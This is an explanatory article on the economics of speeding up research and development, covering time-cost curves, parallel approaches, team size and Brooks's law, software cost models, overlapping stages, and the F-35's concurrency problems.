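# The Time-Cost Tradeoff in Research and the Economics of Crash Programs

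## What does it mean to buy time in research?

The time-cost tradeoff in research and development is the relation between how long a project takes and how much it costs. Within limits, a laboratory can usually get a result sooner by spending more. Economists describe this choice with a time-cost curve, which shows the lowest cost of finishing a given project in each possible length of time. Buying time means choosing a faster, more expensive point on that curve.

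The curve comes from the study of weapons. In *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), the economists Peck and Scherer reported on a three-year Harvard Business School project about the development of advanced weapons, working mainly from histories of twelve weapon programs and seven commercial products. Scherer (2011) recalled in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that they first heard the starting idea suggested at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and then expanded on it.

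### The parts of the curve

A graph of a project's cost against its duration looks like a lopsided U, steep on the left and shallow on the right. The hypothetical project below has such a curve. Each row shows the cheapest way to finish in the stated number of months, and the last column shows the cost of each month saved compared with the row above.

| Duration (months) | Lowest cost ($ million) | Extra cost per month saved ($ million) |
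|---|---|---|
| 60 | 104 | – |
| 54 | 102 | −0.33 |
| 48 | 100 | −0.33 |
| 42 | 103 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 112 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 130 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 166 | 6.0 |
| under 22 | impossible | – |

At the slow end, shortening the schedule from 60 months to 48 saves money, because a project that drags on still has to pay for managers, heating and specialists who are waiting for work. Peck and Scherer called this the overhead effect. Tate's *Acquisition Cycle Time* (2016) describes the same pattern in software, drawing on a model that Lawrence Putnam published in 1978. In Putnam's model, any given set of requirements has a most efficient schedule. Beyond it, cost grows roughly in a straight line with duration because the staff are not fully busy.

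This part of the curve explains an early objection. At an informal meeting in the early 1960s, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that there was no tradeoff and that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer took this to be a point about overheads. On that reading, Schriever was right about projects slower than 48 months in the table but wrong about faster ones. The disagreement is then about which side of that point real programs fall on, and a diagram can't show that. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) granted that cost may well rise again at long durations, but thought it unlikely that cost would rise with duration over the whole range.

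The project costs least when it takes 48 months. Each month cut from that schedule adds to the cost, and most of the argument about haste concerns these shorter schedules. The first six months saved cost half a million dollars each, while the last six cost six million each.

The curve stops at a minimum time, here 22 months, and no amount of money can make the project faster than that. Metcalfe and Georghiou (2026) describe this limit in *Science Policy*, an essay they wrote in 1985 for the body that advised the British government on its science budget. They mark the minimum time and the least cost of achieving it. A sponsor who spends less than that must wait longer, and each further cut in the budget adds more delay than the last. Below some threshold of spending, the results never arrive, however long the sponsor waits.

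The gap between the minimum time and the cheapest schedule varies with the kind of work, and halving the project's duration, as in the table, may be optimistic. Tate reports that complex software projects are only slightly compressible in Putnam's model, and that attempts to go much faster than the efficient schedule generally fail. An Aerospace Corporation study of space probes found that development time rose with technical complexity. Nearly all the partial or complete mission failures happened when NASA tried to build and launch a probe in less time than its complexity called for. Some of those probes did launch on the hurried date, so judging projects only by whether they met their dates would miss these failures.

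A crash program is a project run close to its minimum time, with cost a secondary concern. In the table, it is the 24-month version, which costs $166 million, compared with $100 million for the unhurried version. The term describes a project's position on the time-cost curve, whatever its size, so even a small project can be a crash program, while a huge project run at its cheapest pace is not.

### Convexity and elasticity

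Economists call a curve of this shape convex, which in research means that each month cut from the schedule costs more than the one before. If C(T) is the lowest cost of finishing in time T, then C falls as T grows toward the cheapest point, but by less and less.

Each additional month saved should cost more than the last, because a sensible manager uses the cheapest way of saving time first, then the second cheapest, until only extravagant measures remain. Metcalfe and Georghiou give another reason, more specific to research. Everyone on a project works from the same fixed stock of existing knowledge, so adding people and equipment brings diminishing returns.

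Because the cost curve is convex, the cost of the first cuts to a schedule is a bad guide to the cost of later ones. Suppose the sponsor of the project in the table cuts the schedule from 48 months to 42, sees the cost rise by only $3 million, and concludes that each month saved costs half a million dollars. At that rate a 24-month schedule would cost $112 million, but the actual figure is $166 million. The curve is almost flat near its lowest point, however, so a sponsor can shorten a project by several months at little extra cost.

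To compare projects of different sizes one needs a measure without dollars or months in it. The time-cost elasticity is the percentage by which cost rises when a project's duration falls by one percent:

elasticity = (percentage rise in cost) / (percentage cut in duration)

Shortening the schedule by 20 percent, from 30 months to 24, raises the cost by about 27.7 percent, from $130 million to $166 million. The elasticity over that step is 27.7/20, or roughly 1.4, so each one percent cut from the schedule adds about 1.4 percent to the cost.

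The elasticity applies to a stretch of the curve rather than to the whole project, since the curve is much flatter near 48 months than near 24. It is negative on the overhead stretch, where shortening the project saves money.

There are good reasons to expect real time-cost curves to be convex, though a particular project's curve may not be. In the 1960s the case for convexity rested much more on reasoning than on measurement. Scherer wrote in 1966 that estimating the curve from data was exceptionally difficult because nobody can run the same research project several times under controlled conditions. Network studies of project schedules had suggested a convex shape, but most of them assumed diminishing returns to manpower, which comes close to assuming convexity. Scherer's paper derived the shape from uncertainty about which approach would work, without that assumption. In 1967 Thomas Marschak,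 an economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, published theorems that allowed for a convex curve but also for important exceptions.

### Where the extra money goes

Peck and Scherer named three ways to save time, each of which wastes money differently. A project can follow parallel paths, trying several approaches to one problem at once although one success would be enough, so it pays for work that turns out to be unnecessary. It can put more people on a task, which shortens the task, but each added person contributes less than the one before. It can also overlap stages, starting a later stage such as production before an earlier one such as testing has finished, so some of the later work rests on guesses and may need redoing.

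A crash program typically uses all of these at once. It has already exhausted the cheap measures, so it can only go faster by duplicating efforts, adding more people to the same work, and acting on guesses.

### What the curve holds fixed

Every point on a time-cost curve refers to the same result at the same quality. *Cost, Schedule, and Performance Tradeoffs in the Acquisition of Major Weapon Systems* (Voltz, 1992) states that, with performance held constant, cost tends to rise whether the schedule is stretched or shortened. If performance can vary, almost any combination of time and cost is possible, because a project can always finish early and cheaply by delivering less.

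*Telling Time* (Pickar and Franck, 2021) describes a toy project in which two teams carry out two tasks, one after the other. Each task takes either one period or two, with equal chances, and each team costs one unit per period. The manager must decide in advance when the second team will be ready. If it is ready early, it may sit idle on full pay, and if it is ready late, the project may lose a period waiting for it. The manager can also cut a task short, but this reduces performance.

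Suppose performance must be 100 out of 100. Under these rules, having the second team ready early gives an expected duration of 3 periods and an expected cost of 3.5 units. Having it ready late gives 3.5 periods and 3 units, so saving half a period costs half a unit. If the requirement falls to 85, the manager can stop the first task after one period whether or not it is complete, and the expected figures drop to 2.5 periods and 2.5 units. The project is now both faster and cheaper because the manager has accepted a worse product, which has its own time-cost tradeoff curve.

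The swap is harder to spot in a real project because only one version exists. The sponsor settles on one set of specifications and receives the system on one date, and as Voltz notes, nobody can then know for certain what a different system would have cost or when it would have arrived. A time-cost curve is therefore mostly a set of claims about projects that never happened. Anyone who says that a program saved two years at no extra cost is comparing it with an imagined slower project, which might not have produced the same thing.

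Luck is a further complication in research. Nobody knows at the outset which approach will succeed, so the time and cost on the two axes are expected values, averages over the ways the work might turn out. One quick, cheap success therefore doesn't refute the curve.

### Moving along the curve and shifting it

A research project can finish sooner in two ways, and confusing them is a serious mistake. Spending more to get the same result earlier with existing methods moves the project along its time-cost curve. Better methods shift the whole curve, so that the project costs less for any given duration or takes less time at any given level of spending.

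According to Metcalfe and Georghiou, the shape and position of the curve depend on existing knowledge in the field, the technology of research and how the research is organized. New knowledge usually improves the tradeoff, but the tradeoff can also worsen. If exploring a field of science is like working a mineral deposit, the easy finds eventually run out and the cost of further advances rises sharply.

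Hurrying raises a laboratory's costs, even though a better-equipped laboratory may finish sooner and spend less. The first laboratory in the table took 48 months and spent $100 million. Finishing in 36 months with the same instruments would cost it $112 million. A hypothetical second laboratory with better instruments finishes the same project in 36 months for $95 million. It is faster because of its instruments, not because it hurried, and it too would have to pay extra to finish in 30 months.

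One useful test is whether a change would also lower the cost of the unhurried version. Better instruments shift the curve because they would lower that cost, while adding a night shift is only a move along the curve. The test is harder to apply when the project pays for its own improvements. If a laboratory buys a faster machine that was already on the market, and the purchase makes sense only because of a tight deadline, the machine is a way of buying time and its price belongs in the cost of the faster schedule.

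Firms can differ in the same way as the two laboratories. *Fast-mover advantages* (Hawk, Pacheco-de-Almeida and Yeung, 2013) uses the term "intrinsic speed capabilities" for a firm's ability to carry out investment projects faster than its competitors. Such a firm has a better time-cost curve, so a rival that tries to match its dates by spending alone will pay much more for the same speed.

A project can also finish sooner by being run better, without a more expensive schedule or a better method. The curve shows the lowest possible cost at each duration, and badly run projects lie above it. A program with muddled decisions and idle staff can often become both faster and cheaper by moving closer to the curve. This may be common. In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) estimated elasticities for 459 oil and gas investment projects and found negative ones in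 about 88 percent of them, though the figure doesn't carry over directly to research. A firm that can still save both time and money doesn't need to buy time yet.

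## Why does trying several approaches at once cost more?

A laboratory that tries several approaches in parallel pays for all of them, whereas one that tries them in series can stop at the first success. Scherer repeats the story that Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials on the way to a workable filament for the electric lamp. Edison could in principle have tested all 1,600 at once, perhaps at the same cost per test, but he would then have paid for every test even if the tenth material had worked.

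So parallel work costs more even if rushing doesn't make anyone less efficient. The wartime atomic bomb program accepted that extra cost when it backed several ways of producing fissile material, as AI companies do when they run many experiments at once.

### Ten approaches, one success needed

Scherer's 1966 model quantifies the wasted spending when several approaches are tried at once. A project has N possible approaches. Each costs M, takes one period and fails with probability q, independently of the others. One success solves the problem, and further successes add nothing. The probability that at least one approach works is 1 − q^N. Once the manager has chosen N, that probability is fixed, and the only remaining decision is when to try each approach.

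Suppose the manager spreads the approaches evenly over T periods, with N/T in each. The first batch costs NM/T for certain. The second batch goes ahead only if every approach in the first one failed, which has probability q^(N/T). The third goes ahead only if both earlier batches failed, which has probability q^(2N/T), and so on. The expected cost is therefore

E(C) = (NM/T) × [1 + q^(N/T) + q^(2N/T) + … + q^(N(T−1)/T)]

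or NM/T times the sum of q^(Nt/T) for t from 0 to T−1. Each term in the bracket is the probability that the project is still running in that period, so the bracket is also the expected duration. (A project ends when something works or when the last approach has failed.) Expected cost is just spending per period times the expected number of periods.

Scherer's example has ten approaches with a 0.2 chance each, which gives an overall chance of success of 0.89. The formula yields these figures:

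| Periods planned (T) | Approaches per period | Expected cost | Expected time (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10M | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.6M | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.0M | 2.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5M | 4.46 |

In the two-period plan, the first five approaches cost 5M. There is about a one-in-three chance that all five fail, so the second five add about 1.6M on average.

Moving from ten periods to five saves about two periods on average and costs an extra 0.5M. Moving from two periods to one saves only a third of a period and costs an extra 3.4M. Per period saved, the second move is about forty times as expensive.

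If ten approaches are split into two batches of five, there is a two-in-three chance that the first batch succeeds and the second is not needed. If two approaches are tried one after the other, there is only a one-in-five chance that the second is not needed. Scherer's proof follows the same logic. If q^(N/T), the chance that every approach in a batch fails, were equal to 1, spreading the work out would only divide the same total cost into T equal parts. It is always less than 1 for an approach worth trying, so cost falls as T grows. But as the batches shrink, q^(N/T) rises toward 1, so each further delay saves less and the time-cost curve is convex.

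### Deadlines and near-certainty

Saving most of the trials for later meets a deadline at slightly lower cost than running equal batches, because an early success would make the remaining trials unnecessary. Scherer computed the best plan for 60 approaches, each with a 5 percent chance of success, which together give a 95 percent chance that at least one works. Over six periods, the cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 trials.

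Running all 60 trials at once costs 60M. Running ten in every period costs about 23.8M on average, and the best schedule costs about 23.0M, only 3.3 percent less. Nearly all of the saving comes from having some points at which the project can stop, so choosing the schedule carefully adds very little.

The back-loaded schedule also takes longer on average, about 2.9 periods against 2.4, so it suits a manager who cares only about the final deadline. In Scherer's numerical experiments, running slightly more trials early on worked better for managers who care about average completion time, though again the difference in cost was small.

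A demand for near-certain success matters far more. If each approach has a 5 percent chance of working, a project needs 14 of them for an even chance of success and 90 for a 99 percent chance. Moving from the lower target to the higher one raises a laboratory's expected cost only from about 10M to about 20M if it tries the approaches in series, because it would seldom reach the later trials, but from 14M to 90M if it runs them all at once. Scherer compared one-period schedules with 25-period schedules and found that the shorter schedule multiplied cost by about 1.4 for a 50 percent chance of success, 2.0 for 80 percent, 3.0 for 95 percent and 4.3 for 99 percent. A sponsor who insists on both speed and near-certainty pays in full for many backups, most of which a slower project would never have started.

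### Learning, unequal odds and shared work

Real approaches rarely have equal odds. Suppose two approaches each have a 50 percent chance, so the pair succeeds 75 percent of the time. Trying the second only if the first fails costs 1.5M and takes 1.5 periods on average. A pair with chances of 60 and 37.5 percent also succeeds 75 percent of the time, but trying the better one first lowers the averages to 1.4M and 1.4 periods. Running both at once costs 2M and takes one period in either case, so it adds more cost and saves less time when the odds are unequal.

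Spreading trials out also lets a laboratory learn from one before starting the next. A failure may show which approach to try next, or make the remaining ones more likely to succeed. A laboratory that starts everything on the first day learns these lessons too late to use them. Learning therefore lowers the cost of the slower schedules and shortens them somewhat, but doesn't change the cost or length of the all-at-once schedule.

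Cross-fertilization, in which teams working at the same time help one another, can reduce the cost of parallel work. If two approaches each cost 1M and have a 10 percent chance of success, trying them in series costs 1.9M on average, because the second is needed 90 percent of the time. If the teams can share a test rig and run both trials at once for 1.8M, the parallel plan is both faster and cheaper. Stopping early saves little on average when early success is unlikely, so even a modest saving from working together can make the faster plan cheaper over part of the time-cost curve.

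Scherer doubted that such economies were usually large enough, though he conceded there was little evidence. He thought that teams learn more from finished trials than from unfinished ones running in parallel, and that a small project can hire specialists as consultants or rent time on outside equipment. He also suspected that parallel teams inside one organization give a project fewer independent chances of success than their number suggests, because they tend to follow the ideas their leaders favor. His example was the Air Force's early attachment to heat sinks, which protect a warhead re-entering the atmosphere by absorbing the heat.

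### How uncertain is development?

All this assumes that a manager can't pick the best approach at the start, which people disagreed about in the 1950s. Some in the Air Force argued that planners could specify a future weapon so completely that manufacturers could prepare the production equipment while engineers were still designing the weapon. According to the historian Hounshell (1997), a few economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, grew skeptical of this claim and began a small case-study project under Burton Klein.

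Their colleagues Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared early and late estimates of production cost for 22 major items of military equipment. On average, the latest estimate was 6.5 times the earliest, or between 2.4 and 3.2 times after adjusting for inflation and changes in the number produced. Estimates for cargo and tanker aircraft, which involved only modest advances, changed little, while those for missiles rose the most.

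The spread of these errors matters more than their size when choosing among approaches. If every design cost three times its estimate, the one with the lowest estimate would still be the cheapest. But even after the adjustments, some missiles stayed near their first estimates while others reached seven times theirs or more, so no standard correction could rank them correctly.

Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, added that developers could often reduce this uncertainty cheaply. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine allowed much better predictions than a design study. The test cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million, in programs where serious problems could still appear after $150 million had been spent. By the time a developer had spent a third to a half of the money, it was usually fairly clear which engines would be good. Klein compared the developer's task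 to solving a crime by eliminating suspects quickly.

Scherer disputed part of this in a comment printed with Klein's paper. He agreed that developers learn early whether a design is technically feasible, but thought they usually learn about its reliability, operating cost and military usefulness much later. A cheap early test would then settle only part of the choice. He also guessed that less than 30 percent of the overruns in time and cost that his Harvard group had studied came from technical trouble that nobody could have foreseen or avoided. For example, one fighter went through four engines, but its planners had known from the beginning that it might use any of them. Klein wanted much more evidence before accepting this, and objected that the right decision often becomes obvious only afterward. Neither had the data to settle it. If Scherer's guess was roughly right, better planning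 could have replaced some of the hedging.

Scherer also identified two drawbacks of parallel work that he later left out of his model. It spreads a small number of first-rate engineers over many efforts, so the tenth approach may get a weaker team than the first. It also gives managers more alternatives than they can evaluate. He had seen project groups break down because they had too many alternatives, which caused the delays that parallel work is supposed to prevent.

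### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, published an example in 1961 in which parallel work saved both time and money. Scherer repeated it in 2011. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter and can build prototypes of competing designs, each costing $10 million and taking 20 months. A prototype has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. Otherwise it reveals a poor design, which will also work eventually but needs another $100 million and 50 months.

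A manager who builds one prototype and develops whatever it reveals can expect to spend

10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = $90 million

and to take 58 months. With two prototypes at once, the chance of at least one good design rises to 64 percent. The expected cost is

20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million

and the expected time is 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it reduces expected development spending by $12 million. A third would save only another $7.2 million, so beyond two prototypes further speed costs money even in Nelson's example.

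Scherer replied that Nelson had left out the option of trying designs one at a time. A manager in no hurry would build one prototype, drop it if the design was poor, and build another. If the manager allows up to three attempts and develops the third design whatever its quality, the expected cost is $80.4 million and the expected time is 65.7 months. This is cheaper but slower than every parallel plan, so including it restores the tradeoff between time and cost. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

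| Most prototypes allowed | Schedule | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single attempt | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | both at once | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| 2 | one at a time | 84.0 | 62.8 |
| 3 | all at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| 3 | one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| 4 | all at once | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| 4 | two, then two more if needed | 83.7 | 51.1 |
| 4 | one at a time | 78.2 | 67.4 |

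In Nelson's comparison, going from one prototype to two changes the odds of finding a good design as well as the schedule, and the better odds save the money. The three plans that allow four prototypes all have the same 87 percent chance of finding a good design, and among them saving time becomes increasingly expensive. Building the prototypes in pairs instead of one at a time saves about 16 months for $5.4 million, or roughly $0.3 million a month. Building all four at once instead of in pairs saves about seven more months for $12.8 million, or roughly $1.8 million a month.

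Nelson is still right that a sponsor who would otherwise commit to a single design can save both time and money by paying for a second prototype, because that sponsor is not on the time-cost curve to begin with. The advantage depends on cheap prototypes, however. If each one cost more than $12 million, paying for two would no longer be cheaper overall than paying for one. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) had already recommended parallel paths mainly for projects that seek a large advance, face real doubt about the best route and can build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. The Air Force hedged in the 1950s by duplicating whole weapon systems, but by the mid-1960s Glennan, in *Policies for Military Research and Development*, judged the cost prohibitive and preferred to develop promising subsystems that engineers could later combine.

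### Exceptions and mixed schedules

Scherer's proofs cover particular cases, so they don't contradict the exceptions in Marschak's theorems. Real approaches also don't simply succeed or fail at the end of a period. In *The Sequential Selection of Approaches to a Task* (1966), Marschak and J. A. Yahav studied a developer who gets successive estimates of an approach's value along the way but learns its true value only by completing it. The developer starts several approaches and drops some at each decision point. How many to start with depends on how much the early estimates reveal about the final value. Where a small outlay reveals a lot, as in Nelson's example, starting several approaches can pay for itself, so no general theorem can show that it always costs more.

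Most sensible plans therefore try some approaches at once and leave others for later. In 2011 Scherer calculated the most profitable number of trials for a project in which each trial cost $1,000 and had a 1 percent chance of success. A success was worth $25,000 a year until year 25. Spreading the trials over two years was substantially more profitable than running them all in the first, but allowing a third or fourth year added little profit.

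Here the extra time mostly improves the chance of success rather than reducing spending. The best one-year plan had 108 trials and a 66 percent chance of success. The best four-year plan allowed up to 264 trials and had a 93 percent chance, with an expected duration of 1.9 years. Before discounting, expected spending rises only from $108,000 to about $127,000, because the later trials are run only if the earlier ones fail.

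### When a second success is worth having

The case against parallel work weakens if extra successes have value. With 50 approaches and a 5 percent chance each, a laboratory that tries them all at once has a 92 percent chance of at least one success and a 10 percent chance of five or more. If several succeed, it can choose the best or sell different versions to different customers. A laboratory that tries them one at a time and stops at its first success has only that one to use.

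In 2011, Scherer modeled parallel research projects as darts thrown at a board of 100 hidden payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. Hitting the same payoff twice earned nothing extra. He ran 40 experiments with up to 100 throws each. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, the most profitable number of throws was at least 100. At higher costs the best number generally fell, but the results became erratic because they depended heavily on hitting the few large payoffs. At $8,000 a throw, 20 throws still made an average profit of about $80,000, even though the average payoff was only $7,032. Much of that profit must have come from luck, and Scherer himself described the 20-throw results as lucky.

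In such a case, the laboratory that tries several approaches at once pays for a better or more varied result as well as an earlier one, so comparing its costs with those of a laboratory that stops at the first success overstates the cost of finishing sooner. A manager who sets a quality standard in advance can still try approaches one at a time and stop when one meets it. Scherer expected this slower schedule to remain cheaper for any fixed standard.

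## Why do larger teams and overlapping stages cost more?

Speeding up a project raises its cost even when everyone agrees on the approach. To finish a known design sooner, a manager can enlarge the team or overlap the stages, but both add costs.

### Communication in a growing team

Doubling a team rarely halves the time a job takes, because some steps have to wait for others and people working on the same task have to keep each other informed. *Approaches to Calculating Systems Engineering Schedule in Parametric Cost Models* (Gaffney, Valerdi and Ross, 2009) attributes part of this limit to the burden of communication, which grows with the square of the number of people who must talk to one another.

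A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Suppose that keeping in touch costs each pair 4 percent of one person's time, and that a job needs 100 person-months of other work. (A person-month is one person's work for a month.)

| Team size | Pairs | Useful work per month (person-months) | Duration (months) | Labor paid for (person-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
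| 5 | 10 | 4.6 | 21.7 | 109 |
| 10 | 45 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 122 |
| 20 | 190 | 12.4 | 8.1 | 161 |
| 25 | 300 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 192 |
| 30 | 435 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 238 |

Going from five people to ten saves more than nine months and takes 13 extra person-months, while going from 20 to 25 saves only about 11 days and takes 31 extra person-months. A team of 30 is slower than a team of 25, so this job takes at least about 7.7 months, however many people the manager hires.

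The table assumes that everyone has to talk to everyone else, which managers try to avoid. If 20 people work in four teams of five and only the team leaders talk across teams, they need 46 links instead of 190. But this works only if the job divides into parts that the teams can build separately.

### Brooks's law

Newcomers also need training. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, claimed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers produce little while they learn, and the people who know the project best have to stop their own work to teach them.

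Whether the project really finishes later depends on how much work is left. Imagine that a team of ten gains five newcomers. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. After that, all fifteen are equally productive. Even if communication costs nothing, the results are mixed:

| Work left (person-months) | Months left without hiring | Months left with hiring | Labor without hiring (person-months) | Labor with hiring (person-months) |
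|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 20 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 60 | 72.5 |

Hiring adds 12.5 person-months of labor in every row, ten for the newcomers' training and 2.5 for their teachers' time. It delays the project only if the original team would have finished within two and a half months. Hiring with six months to go saves more than a month, while hiring with three months to go saves about five days for the same added labor.

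Abdel-Hamid, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, studied these effects with a computer model in which hiring, training and progress influence one another. *The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) used the model to simulate a real software project and test how far extra people could replace extra time. In a 1991 book, Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick concluded that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. In these simulations, the rates at which staff leave, join and learn the job can raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent, according to *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*.

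A simulation depends on its builder's assumptions about training and hiring, so it can show when Brooks's law would fail but not how often it does. Data from finished projects help only a little more. *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* comes from QSM, a company that Lawrence Putnam founded and that sells software estimates. It found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. Extra staff saved small projects some time, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. In large projects, team size affected cost and quality more than schedule. But comparing large teams with small ones doesn't quite test Brooks's law, because a team that was large from the start did not have to absorb newcomers halfway through.

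Brooks didn't treat the law as exact. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) reports that twenty years later he still considered it the best "zeroth order approximation to the truth", meaning a very rough first guess. Managers often ignore it. In a British study that McConnell cites, about half of the managers whose projects had overrun by more than 30 percent tried adding staff.

### How steep is the penalty?

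Putnam's equation gives a much larger penalty for haste than other software models do. It relates effort, in person-months, to duration:

effort × duration⁴ = B × (size / productivity)³

Size is usually the number of lines of code, and B is an adjustment for special skills. For a given project everything on the right is fixed, so effort varies with the inverse fourth power of duration. Cutting the schedule by 10 percent multiplies effort by 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, so the project needs 52 percent more effort. (QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* prints the left side as a division, but its own example, in which a 40 percent cut multiplies effort by 7.7, requires a multiplication.)

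QSM considers that 40 percent cut impossible. The equation applies only between a project's minimum time and about 1.3 times that minimum. A project at the slow end still needs only 35 percent of the effort it would need at the fast end.

The evidence is a database of about 4,000 projects from around the world, and QSM admits that the figures are rough. Firms round their durations to whole months and favor 12, 18 and 24. QSM rejected one set of 104 projects because 28 reported exactly 12 months. It describes four as approximately the right exponent and says nearly 20 years of use have given very good results. The equation is hard to refute with a single project because estimators usually calculate productivity by putting the finished project's size, effort and duration into the same equation, so some value of productivity will always make it fit.

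Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), published in 1981 and calibrated on 63 completed projects, adds much less effort for a shortened schedule than Putnam's equation does. Cutting the schedule to 75 percent of normal raises effort by 23 percent in the 1981 model, whereas Putnam's equation would more than triple it. A 2000 revision, which combined data from 161 projects with expert judgment, raised the increase to 43 percent. QSM objects that models of this type estimate effort from size and then derive the schedule from effort, roughly as its cube root, so the planned schedule doesn't affect effort. COCOMO does adjust effort for a hurried schedule, but only as one of many multipliers.

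Gaffney and colleagues fitted equations of the same form as Putnam's to real project data and got three quite different results. The table compares the effect of a 10 percent schedule cut in each model. The COCOMO figures are interpolated.

| Model | Change in effort for a 10 percent shorter schedule |
|---|---|
| Putnam's equation, from QSM | +52% |
| COCOMO, 1981 | about +5% |
| COCOMO, 2000 | about +9% |
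| Gaffney and colleagues, case 1 | +10% |
| Gaffney and colleagues, case 2 | +1% |
| Gaffney and colleagues, case 3 | −7% |

Much of this disagreement probably comes from comparing different projects. A good team finishes sooner and more cheaply than a bad one, which can hide the cost of haste or even make it look negative, as in case 3. Gaffney and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether a past project was rushed, stretched out or normal. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking managers in surveys what the same project would have cost at another speed, but the answers are guesses.

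Another difficulty is that the original estimate affects the project itself, because managers hire and plan according to it. Abdel-Hamid discusses a project that took 380 days, for which an estimating model would have predicted 237. Analysts would normally call this an error of about 38 percent, but that assumes the project would still have taken 380 days if managers had planned around the lower estimate. A low estimate can also rush a project unintentionally. Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *Investigating the Cost/Schedule Tradeoff in Software Development*, used simulations to study how underestimating a program's size can have this effect. In Putnam's equation, if the software turns out 10 percent larger than planned and the deadline stays the same, effort rises by about 33 percent.

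None of these models justifies a precise figure for the cost of haste. The fourth-power law looks like an extreme case, and its 52 percent figure is a poor default for other kinds of research. All of the data also come from human programmers, and AI coding agents may need quite different amounts of training and communication.

### Starting before the information is ready

When project stages overlap, the staff of the later stage have to work from a provisional design. When the design changes, they must find and undo the work that depended on the old version, then do it again. Later changes require more rework because the staff have built more by then.

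Suppose testing a design takes 12 months and preparing its production takes another 12, at $1 million a month. The two stages take 24 months if done in sequence. If the factory starts before testing ends, each month of overlap brings one design change, and each change spoils 10 percent of the factory's work so far. The factory crew makes the repairs at the end, also at $1 million a month.

| Overlap (months) | Cost of rework ($ million) | Months saved after repairs |
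|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

Rework grows roughly with the square of the overlap, so its cost rises faster than the time saved. Beyond about nine months of overlap, adding more delays the project, much as adding too many people late in a project does. A second crew could keep the full time savings by fixing each fault as it appeared, but rework would still cost $0.2 million for each of the first three months of overlap and $1.1 million for each of the last three.

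Overlapping stages is worthwhile when the early information is stable. If testing revealed all the problems in the first six months, factory work could start in month seven and save six months with no rework. Overlap is also worthwhile when rework is cheap. If each change spoiled only 1 percent of the factory work, a complete overlap would save more than 11 months for less than $0.8 million. Managers can reduce rework by starting with things that are unlikely to change, such as the factory building, and leaving specialized tools until later. The wartime bomb project was less able to take such precautions and skipped some pilot plants.

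### The F-35

The US Department of Defense began developing the F-35 fighter in 2001, planning to test and produce it at the same time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, objected in 2006 that production would start with less than 1 percent of testing complete. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) recounts that the department considered the risk acceptable and went ahead. By the 2010 fiscal year, the department had bought 58 aircraft, with about 2 percent of the flight tests done.

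Testing then turned up problems such as cracks in the bulkheads. Engineers had to change the design, the factory had to change its production line, and mechanics had to modify finished aircraft. In 2012, GAO estimated that these retrofits would cost at least $373 million for the first four production lots. A year later the estimate for the same lots was about $900 million, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 American aircraft, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*. The program office expected to spend another $827 million on the next six lots. A later Pentagon estimate, which Drew reported for FlightGlobal, put the total at $1.69 billion, including $500 million for faults not yet found.

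That is only about 3 percent of the $57.8 billion that the department planned to spend on those ten lots, so retrofits were a small part of the program's troubles. The whole program's estimated cost rose by $163 billion between 2001 and 2012. GAO blamed overlap for most of the program's instability, including late deliveries and delays in training pilots, but did not calculate how much of the cost increase was due to overlap. The aircraft also had many other problems, including late software and parts shortages.

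Although the department got aircraft before testing ended, the program's original development phase ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). A program with less overlap might have finished even later, but the department's remedy was to reduce the overlap. Between 2002 and 2012, it cut the number of aircraft it planned to buy by 2017 from 1,591 to 365. Waiting was also expensive, since extending the lives of 450 older fighters to fill the gap would cost almost $5 billion.

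The program has since repeated the mistake with TR-3, an upgrade to the aircraft's computers. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, kept building aircraft for TR-3 while the upgrade's hardware and software were unfinished. By May 2025 the program had accepted 174 aircraft that were not fit for combat, and it withheld about $5 million of the payment for each. The Pentagon's test office found that no combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 was delivered in fiscal 2025, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026).

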